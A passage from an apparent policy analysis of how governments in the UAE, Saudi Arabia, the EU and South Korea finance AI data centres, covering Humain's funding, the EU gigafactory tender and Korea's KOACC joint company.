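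The promise to Washington complicates this. If MGX accepts a lower return on an American data centre because the investment helps G42 get chips, then Abu Dhabi is subsidising the American company. The EU test would ignore the diplomatic motive. But a private investor who also owned G42 would care about its chips, and might make the same choice for commercial reasons alone. It is hard to say more without the terms of each deal.

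The domestic stakes are more doubtful. Microsoft and Silver Lake have invested in G42, which suggests that private buyers saw value in its shares. But these investments do not show that each new building earns a market return, and the main lenders and shareholders all have ties to Abu Dhabi. When MGX's fund bought into Khazna, Sheikh Tahnoun chaired both the buyer and Khazna's parent company. The fund's outside investors had reason to object to an inflated price, but the public cannot check what price they accepted.

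Returns are just as unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that analysts criticised Mubadala and its Saudi counterpart almost a decade ago for investing heavily in speculative technology companies, and concludes that some of the criticism was warranted. That is a reason for caution about the new investments, though a data centre with a long lease is a much safer asset than a start-up.

### Secrecy and the allegations about the chip deal

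G42's defenders can point out that it is unusually open about who uses its American chips. It has agreed to build a monitoring system that shows American officials the users in real time, and Microsoft has gained the right to audit how G42 uses its technology. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that when critics attacked the July 2026 upgrade of the UAE's export status, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate". The monitoring and audits address the concern that Chinese companies might use the chips, but they do not reveal what G42 pays for loans, land or power.

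The Senate staff report says a sequence of business deals and American policy decisions raises "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. According to the report, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to pay about $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's dollar-linked digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The report also lists ten later American decisions that benefited the UAE, including the preliminary deal for 500,000 chips a year and the approval of 35,000 for G42.

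Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected the idea when Democrats raised it at a congressional hearing in February 2026. He said it assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, and that this was untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct against any party.

Some of the evidence supports Helberg. Humain received the same approval as G42, for the same number of chips, in the same announcement. The May 2025 repeal of a rule that would have capped the UAE's chip purchases also helped many other countries.

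The favourable treatment of MGX is harder to explain as general policy. Under the July 2026 rule, officials intend to "favorably review" applications for chip exports to the UAE that involve MGX, and the rule has no similar provision for any other Emirati company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. The Commerce Department justified the upgrade as a whole by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its help in the war with Iran. The president's family took money from a man whose companies needed the president's approval. This is a serious conflict of interest, but the public record does not show that the president gave approval in exchange for the money.

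### The strikes of March 2026

Gulf governments had long promoted their countries to investors as safe places to build, but this became harder after the war with Iran began in February 2026. Iranian missile and drone attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

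Six people told Reuters the UAE was quietly revising the five-gigawatt plan. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. Officials were also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data and adding interceptors and jamming equipment to the design. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously.

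Reuters could not determine what the changes would cost. Smaller, scattered sites would each need their own power connections and backup equipment, and building underground is expensive. A private lender would want a higher interest rate for the risk of a missile strike, or a guarantee against the resulting losses, since ordinary property insurance usually excludes war.

Abu Dhabi can take on this risk in a way that most private owners cannot. If it pays for the air defences from its military budget and absorbs the losses from an attack, it will give the campus valuable in-kind support that the $30 billion does not include.

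## State sponsorship and outside capital in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia also has a state-owned national AI company, Humain, but it wants outside investors to pay for much of the construction. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund with about $900 billion, set up Humain in May 2025. The company builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops AI models, including ALLaM, an Arabic language model it took over from a government agency.

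State capital has paid for most of Humain's growth so far, according to *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). PIF does not appear to have published how much it has invested in Humain. Humain bought $3 billion of shares in another AI company within its first year, when it must have had little revenue, so PIF has presumably provided or backed at least that much.

### What is signed and what is planned

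PIF stopped being Humain's sole owner at the start of November 2026, when Aramco, the national oil company, completed its purchase of 49%. The deal began as a non-binding term sheet, according to Zawya, and took about a year to close. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and adding computing and digital assets. The cash goes to Humain, not PIF, so Humain can build with it. In contrast, when G42 bought e&'s shares in Khazna, the money went to e&.

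The Saudi state owns nearly all of Aramco, so Aramco is hardly an outside investor in Humain. The money it puts into Humain also reduces what it can pay the state in dividends.

Humain may also borrow from the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state development lender. In January 2026 the two agreed on a financing framework of up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 megawatts of data centres. The headline of Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026) is misleading because the agreement was non-binding.

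In November, Humain and Infra signed loan agreements for up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' blog post *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) says up to $293 million is for chips, enough for roughly 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve a gigawatt.

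At Foxconn's price, the chips and servers for 25 megawatts would cost about $800 million, and the first loan would cover a little over a third of that cost. The signed loans add up to more than half the money in the January framework, but they help buy chips for only a tenth of its megawatts. Infra may sign more loans later. Neither side has published the interest rate or how much Humain has drawn. If Infra charged two percentage points less than a commercial bank, Humain would save at most $13 million a year, which is small next to Aramco's cash.

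Private funding is larger but much less certain. In October 2025 Humain announced a partnership with AirTrunk, a data-centre company owned by the American investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) put the initial investment at about $3 billion. It is unclear how much each partner will pay or how much of the investment is binding.

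Humain has also hired Goldman Sachs to advise on a financing package of at least $5.3 billion, two unnamed sources told Reuters reporter Maccioni in May 2026. The money would go towards buildings and chips for two gigawatts of capacity, which would cost about $94 billion at Foxconn's price. The package would cover about 6% of that, so either it is only a first instalment or Humain expects its customers to supply most of the chips.

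A planned $2.5 billion data-centre fund would raise debt and equity from Saudi and foreign investors. BSF Capital, a Saudi investment bank, would run it. In early September the bank still needed the market regulator's approval, which could take two to three months, according to الاقتصادية's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات*. The fund would help finance 250 megawatts of data-centre capacity that Humain is building with a Saudi contractor, Al Moammar Information Systems.

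Al Moammar's contract for those 250 megawatts is worth about $2.3 billion, or $9.4 million per megawatt, compared with $14 million per megawatt at El Paso, though the contract may cover less of the work. The fund would therefore be roughly enough to pay for the buildings, but the chips could cost another $8 billion.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list the company's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. In 2026 he began assembling a team to prepare for the listing, but by September Humain had set no firm timetable or size for the offering, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

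| Source of money | Sum | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PIF's equity | Not public | Invested; amount unclear |
| Aramco's equity | $2.6 billion in cash | Binding; payable during 2026 |
| Infra framework | Up to $1.2 billion | Not binding |
| Infra loans under that framework | Up to $667 million | Binding; amount drawn unclear |
| AirTrunk partnership | About $3 billion | Announced; unclear how much is binding |
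| Bank package | At least $5.3 billion | Not binding; reported in May |
| Data-centre fund | $2.5 billion | Not binding; reported in September |
| Stock-market listing | Not set | Intended by 2029 |

Aside from PIF's unknown contribution, only about $3.3 billion is clearly committed, all of it from Aramco and Infra. The private amounts total about $10.8 billion, but some may be for the same buildings. For example, Infra's framework, the new fund and the first stage of a joint venture between Humain and the telecoms company stc each cover 250 megawatts.

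### Why the state wants to pay less

In an interview with Hancock, Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal said PIF has told the companies it owns that they "must reduce their draw on the sovereign". This is an adviser's account and not PIF's own wording, but it is consistent with the fund having scaled back some of its giga-projects, the enormous developments it had been building across the kingdom.

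Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, another consultancy, told Hancock that Humain also wants foreign shareholders because they could help it keep its access to American chips. A Saudi pension fund would relieve PIF's budget as well as an American company would, but it would not help Humain with the US government.

So far PIF has mostly shifted the cost to other parts of the state, which matters both for the budget and for judging subsidies. Aramco's purchase is much weaker evidence of market terms than a private investor's would be, because the same government controls the buyer and the seller.

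Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, if developers deliver about half of the capacity they have announced. The firm advises on such deals and has a debt and capital advisory business in the region, so it gains if people believe the kingdom is, in its words, "a build-out waiting to be financed".

The firm's main evidence that the market has room to grow is that Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person, compared with around 50 in the UAE and the United States. Capacity per person is a poor guide to demand for AI data centres, which can serve customers anywhere.

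The $42 billion also looks too low to include many chips. At Foxconn's price, it would buy about 0.9 gigawatts of complete capacity, whereas half of Humain's 2030 target is 1.5 gigawatts. Even on the $42 billion estimate, the kingdom needs $10 billion of equity, almost four times what Aramco is paying. The rest depends on lenders, who will want to see customers first. Nexithon Technologies reports that Infra requires a project to have customers for at least half its capacity, either under contract or in advanced negotiations.

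### Investing in customers

Humain has tried to attract some customers by investing in them. In November 2025 it agreed with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to develop a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. It then invested $3 billion in xAI's last funding round before SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to w.media's *HUMAIN invests US$ 3 billion in xAI ahead of SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Humain's stake became SpaceX shares. At the price of Al Moammar's contract, $3 billion would have paid for the buildings of a data centre of about 320 megawatts.

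Humain is also planning a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, which Amin expects to launch by the end of 2026. It will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to place staff in the kingdom. Soliman describes the plan as industrial policy carried out through a venture fund.

Whether demand bought this way is real depends on what Humain pays for the shares. Suppose it invests $100 million in a start-up, which agrees to spend $60 million on Saudi computing time over three years. If the shares are worth $100 million and the computing time is sold at the market price, the revenue is real. The start-up needed the computing time anyway, and the investment only persuaded it to buy in Saudi Arabia. If the shares are worth only $70 million, Humain has overpaid by $30 million, so half of its new revenue is its own money coming back, and the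 start-up has received a hidden discount of 50%.

On this test the xAI stake looks fairly good. Humain bought its shares in a funding round, presumably at the same price as the other investors, and xAI needs an enormous amount of computing capacity. But the stake gives Humain little influence. SpaceX paid $250 billion for xAI (Alexander, 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*), so Humain owned only about 1% of it. The data centre depends on what *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing* (Middle East AI News, 2026) calls a framework agreement, and Humain's stake is too small to make SpaceX go ahead with the project.

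The venture fund is more doubtful. A start-up that can raise money easily has no reason to accept conditions on where it does its computing, unless Humain offers a better price than other investors. The fund may therefore attract companies that other investors have turned down, or overpay for good ones. A company can also meet the condition by opening an office in Riyadh, which creates no demand for computing.

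Even when the price is fair, these customers are worth less to a lender than an ordinary anchor customer. Meta can pay its rent at Hyperion from its advertising business, but a start-up that pays Humain with Humain's money can do so only until the money runs out. That is most likely to happen in a downturn, when Humain would struggle to find other tenants. Alexander says similar "circular financing" between American chipmakers and AI companies has also been controversial.

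Customers that do not depend on Humain's money would be much better evidence, and there are some signs of them. In October 2026 Humain announced an 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain did not name the customer, so outsiders cannot check whether Humain owns shares in it. Nebius, a cloud company, may take up to 50 megawatts at a site on the Red Sea from late 2027. Humain has also agreed to reserve at least 50 megawatts for models from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*.

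These three total about 150 megawatts. Aramco also plans to use Humain's data centres, but as a 49% owner it is not an independent customer either.

### Targets and working capacity

In September 2026 Humain's targets were 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. By November it had raised the 2030 target to 3 gigawatts. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021. Humain's original 2030 target was about four times that 2026 total, and the new one is more than six times. Much of the existing capacity probably handles ordinary cloud computing, which Alexander says was true of most Gulf capacity at the end of 2024.

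Humain operates one cluster with the American companies AMD and Cisco, and an Nvidia-based cloud that serves Saudi government clients, according to Middle East AI News (2026). There appears to be no public figure for their total size in megawatts. The American licence of November 2025, which covers 35,000 chips, gives a rough sense of scale. Humain's expansion with Nvidia involves about 27,000 chips for 84 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that ratio, the licensed chips would need about 110 megawatts.

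The largest site is Al Sa'ad, a campus in east Riyadh with room for six gigawatts. Construction began in March 2026, and Humain said the first gigawatt would be ready in 2027. That now looks very unlikely. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September Humain chose a contractor for the campus's basic infrastructure on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which usually means the contractor joins before the design is finished. In mid-October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100-megawatt data centre there, with an option to double it.

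Humain told Bloomberg in September that it was still on schedule despite the war with Iran. If Humain had 100 megawatts running at the end of 2026, it would have to add about 725 megawatts a year to reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Saudi Arabia as a whole added fewer than 100 megawatts a year between 2021 and early 2026.

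## Advance purchase of computing time in the EU

The EU has no sovereign wealth fund like Mubadala and no hyperscaler of its own. It has helped to buy supercomputers for years. It now wants much larger data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. It plans to leave their construction to private companies and promise in advance to buy some of the computing time.

### From buying machines to buying time

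The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is a public body through which the EU and participating countries jointly fund supercomputers. It oversees 19 "AI factories", which pair supercomputers with free support for start-ups and small companies. According to a EuroHPC JU presentation, investment in the factories totals €2.6 billion, an average of about €137 million each. The EU pays part of the cost of the machines, and participating countries must contribute at least as much as the EU across EuroHPC JU's whole programme.

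The most powerful AI factory, built around the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has the computing capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100s, older chips that EuroHPC JU uses as a unit of measurement. EU governments concluded that machines of this size were suited mainly to medium-sized AI models. In January 2026 they adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, which created a legal basis for gigafactories with at least three to four times as many advanced chips.

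The regulation gave the EU two ways to support a gigafactory:

- **Capital contribution.** The EU pays up to 17% of the capital expenditure on computing infrastructure, and EuroHPC JU owns the corresponding part of the machines for at least five years.
- **Guaranteed purchase.** The EU commits to buy computing time over at least five years, worth up to the same 17%.

In both cases, one or more participating countries must at least match the EU's money, and the consortium that builds the site pays for everything else, including running costs. The combined public share can therefore reach 34% of the computing infrastructure, close to the 35% maximum that EuroHPC JU proposed for grants in a 2025 draft.

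When EuroHPC JU opened its tender on 30 July 2026, it chose a guaranteed purchase of computing time rather than a capital contribution. The percentage hardly changed, but the consortium receives money from the purchase only once the chips are running. A capital contribution could have helped to pay for the chips when the consortium bought them.

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for up to seven gigafactories in two sizes, each built in two phases:

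| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips in the first phase, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU purchases, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU purchases, expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

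The first phase of a medium site needs only about as much computing capacity as JUPITER already has. The site would meet the regulation's definition of a gigafactory only after its expansion, and the EU has not yet secured the money for that. If all seven sites expanded to their minimum size, they would together have about 930 megawatts, slightly less than Meta's El Paso campus alone.

### From signature to first payment

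Portugal wants a gigafactory at Sines, a deep-water port with undersea data cables. Its state development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, is steering the bid, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Portugal can spend up to €200 million of public money on computing time, which EuroHPC JU would match. The first phase of a large site requires €200 million from national governments, so the bid is presumably for one.

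If Sines wins on those terms, the consortium will sign a framework contract and a first purchase contract, but it will receive no money at that stage and will have to raise the funds to build. Because the EU's contribution is capped at 17% of spending on computing infrastructure, the EU will pay its full €200 million only if the consortium spends at least €1.18 billion on that infrastructure. Foxconn estimates that everything other than chips and servers adds almost 50% to the cost, which would bring the total to about €1.7 billion.

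The consortium has up to 18 months to get the first chips running and pass a technical audit. Public payments begin only after it has done both, and they continue for five years. Portugal and the EU would each pay €40 million a year in equal instalments.

The consortium therefore carries the construction risk. If the site is late, the public buyers start paying later, and if it is never finished, they pay nothing. They do not pay more if it goes over budget, because the consortium has already fixed its prices.

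This is good for taxpayers but less helpful to lenders. At Hyperion, Meta agreed to lease the whole campus and to pay rent even if the buildings were late. EuroHPC JU and its partners pay only for a working site, and they would use only a small part of it. On Epoch AI's cost ratios, a site with €1.18 billion of servers must earn roughly €370 million a year to cover its costs, so €80 million a year would buy about a fifth of the capacity at cost price. A bank can lend against that income, but the consortium still needs customers for the rest.

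At a large site, 60% of the public buyers' computing time would go to platforms on which researchers and developers can train and adapt models, and 40% to ready-made AI services for public administrations and small companies. At medium sites, the split would be equal. The platforms and services cost more to provide than raw computing time, so the public share of the chips could be lower than a fifth.

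Bidders quote an hourly price for each type of chip, fixed for the whole contract, which can last six and a half years. EuroHPC JU expects a large discount in return for committing early. But the price of renting a given chip tends to fall as better ones arrive. A price that looks cheap when the contract is signed in 2027 could be expensive by 2032, unless bidders have already allowed for the fall in their quotes.

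### What the EU has actually committed

Two different sums of €20 billion appear in accounts of the programme, and they are easy to confuse.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five gigafactories, as part of a larger programme called InvestAI. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, the fund would cover about a third of each site's capital expenditure. That would imply total capital expenditure of about €60 billion, or €12 billion per site if all five were built.

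In July 2026, officials expected the tender to unlock more than €20 billion of private investment, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Together with public purchases of up to €10 billion, this gives the €30 billion in many headlines. The tender puts the cost of a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more, so there are now more sites and each is, on paper, much cheaper.

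| Sum | What it is | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | InvestAI fund for up to five sites | Announced in February 2025 |
| More than €20 billion | Private investment in up to seven sites | Expected |
| Up to €10 billion | Purchases by the EU and member states, both phases | Mostly conditional |
| €4 billion | EU share of the expansion | Depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034 |
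| €1 billion | EU share of the first phase | Committed in the current EU budget; none paid to gigafactories |

Only about €1 billion of the €10 billion is committed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). Member states must add at least another €1 billion for the first phase. Eighteen of them have joined the purchasing agreement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, but some had still not made firm financial commitments in November. An Associated Press report published by BNN Bloomberg, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), less accurately described the EU as offering the full €10 billion.

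Before the €4 billion becomes available, EU governments and the European Parliament have to agree on the next long-term budget, and the EU has to set up a successor to EuroHPC JU. Bidders, however, must already submit a binding plan for the expansion. They would have 12 months to carry it out once the money is available.

The €30 billion total is also misleading because it adds investment to revenue. If seven sites cost €30 billion to build, the consortia have to raise all of it before the sites open, and public buyers then pay some of it back over several years through their purchases.

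Even the €10 billion is probably too high. To receive the EU's full €5 billion under the 17% cap, the seven consortia would have to spend more than €29 billion on computing infrastructure alone. At €4–5 billion per site, with about two-thirds of that spent on chips and servers, they would spend only €19–24 billion. The cap would limit EU purchases to roughly €3.2–4 billion, and matching national purchases would bring the public total to €6.5–8 billion. The full €10 billion is plausible only if the sites are considerably larger or more expensive than the tender estimates.

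### The European Investment Bank

The purchases do not pay for construction, so a consortium needs lenders and shareholders. One possible lender is the European Investment Bank (EIB), a public bank owned by the member states. It signed a memorandum of understanding on gigafactories with the Commission on 4 December 2025, according to *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025), published by Awesome Capital, a blog that reposts financial news.

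The tender treats the EIB as a potential investor but does not commit it to investing. Evaluators will judge whether a bidder can credibly fill any gap in its financing, "including anticipated support from the InvestAI Facility and the EIBG", meaning the EIB and its investment fund. InvestAI, the fund announced in 2025, may still put money into gigafactories, but as repayable finance on top of the advance purchases of computing time.

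An EIB loan could matter more to a consortium than the purchase contract, because it would provide cash during construction. Unlike the contract, it would also put public money at risk if the site failed.

In its 2025 draft, EuroHPC JU said industry and private investors would provide about 65% of the capital, "with or without" investment from the EIB and national development banks. If officials still count this way, the expected €20 billion of private investment would include any EIB lending, which is public money.

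### Why the deadline moved twice

The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories in 2025. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said in December that the respondents' plans added up to more than €230 billion over three to five years. These expressions of interest were not binding, and a bid in the tender requires a site, a power supply, a financing plan and fixed prices.

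The deadline for bids was originally 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved it to 3 December after receiving no offers. The lack of offers was weak evidence of low interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies rarely submit bids of this size early.

On 5 November the organisers extended the deadline again, but only for medium-site bids, which are now due on 4 February 2027. Bids for large sites were still due on 3 December. The organisers gave a reason this time in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026): member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments.

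The explanation is believable. A consortium cannot receive EU money unless at least one country has promised to match it. EuroHPC JU guidance allows a government without an approved budget to make a provisional commitment, which it must confirm six weeks before bids close. The new deadline moves that confirmation date from 1 October, when many parliaments are only beginning to debate the next year's budget, to 24 December, when most have finished.

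One alternative source of national money was also no longer available. Member states could use what was left of their grants and loans from the EU's pandemic recovery fund only if they transferred the money to EuroHPC JU by 31 August 2026, just a month after the tender opened.

Delays and bureaucracy were also concerns. Spain plans a gigafactory at Móra la Nova in Catalonia. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported in late September that the bid was far from meeting the EU's timetable. The Catalan government approved the sale of the land only in mid-November, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). The consortium was still aiming for 3 December, so it was presumably bidding for a large site. In Portugal, the head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were interested in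 Sines but worried about bureaucracy.

No count of the bids for large sites appears to be public yet. Until one is published, the lack of submissions in October is weak evidence that companies have lost interest, and the 76 expressions of interest are equally weak evidence that they will build.

EuroHPC JU had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, but it will not receive bids for medium sites until February. If it signs contracts in mid-2027 and the consortia use the full 18 months, the first payments will come around the end of 2028. The delay also leaves less room for another extension, because the committed €1 billion belongs to an EU budget that ends in 2027.

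### Who will use the rest of the capacity?

The hardest part of a gigafactory's business plan is finding customers for the capacity that public bodies do not buy. Bertelsmann Stiftung argued in 2025 that the Commission was treating a shortage of computing capacity as the main obstacle to European AI, when the more important question was whether enough customers would use that capacity.

The organisers allow hyperscalers, the largest customers available, to become anchor customers of a gigafactory. The services that hyperscalers sell from their share "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". For the rest of the site, those conditions require the operator to keep data in the EU, under EU jurisdiction and out of reach of foreign authorities.

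*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European digital policy think tank Open Future, objects that the customers with enough demand to make a gigafactory viable probably include the American companies whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. It cites the European Commission's finding that European data-centre operators already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

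Open Future's second objection is that building ahead of demand means choosing what European AI should look like. If European companies mostly adapt existing models and run them on modest numbers of chips, very large sites may be the wrong thing to build.

The tender contains safeguards against hyperscalers. An EU-controlled company must coordinate each gigafactory, and staff in the EU must run the core systems. The operator must screen all users, including a hyperscaler's customers. A public governance body, made up of the Commission and the countries that provide money, can block a change of ownership or a sensitive agreement with a foreign customer. These rules partly meet a request from KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, to exclude any consortium in which non-European hyperscalers had a dominant or controlling position, although a hyperscaler does not need control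 if it can rent most of the chips.

The tender relies on bidders' promises to diversify their customer base. A gigafactory may start with a few large customers, but bidders must present a "clear, proportionate, and time-bound strategy" for reaching more of Europe's AI companies, researchers and public bodies, on a timetable they propose themselves. Financial feasibility is scored out of 100 points, 25 of which are for a category that considers how broadly a site will serve European users, along with two other factors. Bids can also earn points elsewhere for European benefits.

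Timing weakens this promise further. Leases to hyperscalers usually run for at least ten years, while the chips last about six years and the public purchases last five. If a hyperscaler insists on its usual terms, its lease will outlast both the first set of chips and the public purchases, which are the EU's main source of leverage. A shorter lease would free up capacity sooner, but lenders would like it less.

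Open Future is right about the tension, but the alternative is not obviously better. Without hyperscalers, either the public buyers would have to commit to much more than a fifth of each site, or the consortia would have to persuade banks to lend against demand from European companies that does not exist yet. The EU could reasonably accept an American tenant for a few years to get a European-run site built. That decision would be easier to defend if the EU had limited how much of the capacity the tenant could take and for how long.

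The chips will also come mostly from American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get them, according to Quartz (2026). The organisers expect each site to run European software within four years of opening, but they merely encourage European chips, and only if bidders judge them competitive. Since chips and servers make up about two-thirds of a site's cost, most of the money will go to foreign suppliers even if every customer is European.

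### When a purchase becomes State aid

If public bodies pay the market price for computing time they need, the consortium receives no subsidy. The users do receive one, because the regulation makes the EU's share of the computing time free for public bodies, EU-funded research projects, and the innovation work of small and fast-growing companies.

Three features of the tender could still raise State aid questions, and Spain's bid illustrates two of them.

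Member states can match the EU's purchases of computing time, but any spending on more than that must comply with State aid rules. A government that wanted to rescue a struggling site by buying more of its capacity would therefore need a justification beyond the site's finances.

The same rules apply to support in kind. Bidders must declare any land, equipment or staff that public bodies provide. At Móra la Nova the Catalan government is selling more than 132,000 square metres of land for the project. Any discount on the market price would count as aid.

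A government can also partly own the company that sells it computing time. The telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS and the bank Santander will together own 47% of the Spanish company, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026). The other members of the bid include SETT, a state investment body, and the Catalan government, so public owners will probably hold much of the rest. As a part-owner, Spain would then have an interest in a high price for the computing time it buys.

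Competition is the main protection against overcharging. EuroHPC JU compares all bidders' prices, adjusted for the performance of their chips, so a consortium that overcharges should lose to a cheaper one. Because there are only three places for large sites, this works only if clearly more than three credible consortia bid.

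## A joint company and state-bought chips in South Korea

South Korea finances computing capacity in two ways. It is a minority shareholder in a company that is building a National AI Computing Center, and it buys Nvidia chips and places them with Korean cloud companies. Most of the money goes on the chips, with budgets for 2025 and 2026 totalling more than 3.5 trillion won, while the state's share of the centre's initial capital is 116 billion won (about $80 million).

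### The joint company

Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, leads the private consortium, which includes Samsung Electronics, the internet companies Naver and Kakao, and the telecoms company KT. The Ministry of Science and ICT signed the final agreements with the consortium on 11 May 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. In June the two sides set up a special-purpose company, Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), which began construction in Haenam, in the far south-west, on 3 August. The centre is due to open at the end of 2028 with 15,000 advanced chips.

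The project should cost about 2.5 trillion won ($1.7 billion), but KOACC's shareholders are providing only 400 billion won. The state is contributing 116 billion won and owns 29% of the company. Of the state's money, 80 billion won comes from the ministry's budget and 36 billion won from the National Growth Fund, a public fund under the Financial Services Commission. The fund's committee approved its share on 30 April 2026, according to DigitalToday. Samsung SDS paid 120 billion won for 30%, according to *the state is paying for ai what does the public own*. The official split may slightly understate public ownership, because the "private" consortium includes the regional government of South Jeolla.

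KOACC still has to raise 2.1 trillion won, presumably almost all of it as debt. The state-owned Korea Development Bank has a lending programme for semiconductor facilities that could provide up to 2.5 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. State banks could therefore supply all the debt, though no loan agreement appears to be public yet. If they lent 2.1 trillion won for ten years at one percentage point below the commercial rate, the grant equivalent would be about 150 billion won, more than the state's equity.

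The budget looks realistic, since the site has a 40-megawatt power supply and a data centre of that size would cost about $1.9 billion at Foxconn's price. The number of chips is less certain. The consortium based its proposal on Nvidia's B200, but officials said after the groundbreaking that neither the model nor the figure of 15,000 was fixed, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026). On Foxconn's figures, 40 megawatts would support only about 10,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, though each is much more powerful than a B200.

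KOACC also plans to offer partial service in 2027. The service will use computing resources that Samsung SDS already owns, according to MLex's *Construction begins on South Korea's national AI computing center* (2026), so it will give researchers earlier access without adding capacity.

### Why the first two tenders failed

The ministry originally wanted the state to hold a majority. In the first tender, which closed in May 2025, it offered to invest up to 200 billion won for 51% of the company and asked private partners for about the same amount. Nobody applied. It reopened the tender on 2 June on the same terms, and by 13 June it again had no applicants. In September it tried a third time, with very different terms:

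| | First and second tenders | Third tender |
|---|---|---|
| State's share | 51% | Below 30% |
| Duty to buy out the state | Yes, with interest | None |
| Korean AI chips | 50% by 2030 | No quota; bidders propose a plan |
| Prices | Low prices as a policy aim | Private partners decide; discounts count in the evaluation |
| Tax credit for investment | 1–10% | 15–25% |

The private partners probably found the buyout requirement the hardest term to accept. If the company was wound up, they would have had to buy the state's shares and pay interest, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications*.

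Suppose each side had invested 200 billion won and the company was worth 100 billion won when it closed. Without the duty, each side would have lost about 150 billion won. With it, the private partners would have paid the state 200 billion won plus interest for shares worth about 50 billion won. They would have lost 300 billion won plus the interest in total, and the state would have lost nothing.

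The state's investment would in effect have been a loan with a majority of the votes. The private partners would have guaranteed the government's money, whereas governments that want private investment usually offer the guarantees themselves. Under the final terms, the private side would lose roughly 215 billion won in the same failure, even though it has invested more.

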